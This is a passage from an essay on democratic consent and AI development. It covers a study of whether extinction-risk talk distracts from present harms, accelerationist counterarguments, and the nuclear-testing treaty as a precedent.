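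Critics often add that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but they remained just as worried about bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more than extinction did. The experiments measured public concern, not how governments divide their attention or foundations their money, where a trade-off is more likely.

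Company heads say that AI will change work, government and perhaps the human species, and the democratic objection is that nobody elected them to make these changes. The objection would hold even if every promise about AI came true, just as a surgeon needs a patient's permission even when she is right that an operation would save the patient's life.

Accelerationists can reply that nobody voted for the printing press or the car either, and that a rule requiring everyone's consent would let a small minority block any invention. They can also point to the many people who choose to use AI every day. But people can use a product without agreeing to its effects on society. An office worker may use a chatbot only because her colleagues do, and still wish that none of them had it. She cannot opt out of those effects on her own, the way a patient can refuse a treatment. Communities usually settle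 such decisions by voting, and they might vote to go faster. Slowing down also needs public consent, since much of the harm from delay would fall on sick people.

However, most of the world's people cannot vote in American elections or influence the government of China. Nuclear testing raised the same problem. In 1954 fallout from an American test at Bikini Atoll poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one man died. The United States, which then governed the Marshall Islands, had not asked the people there or Japan for consent. Protests spread around the world, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. France and China did not sign the treaty and continued atmospheric tests for years.
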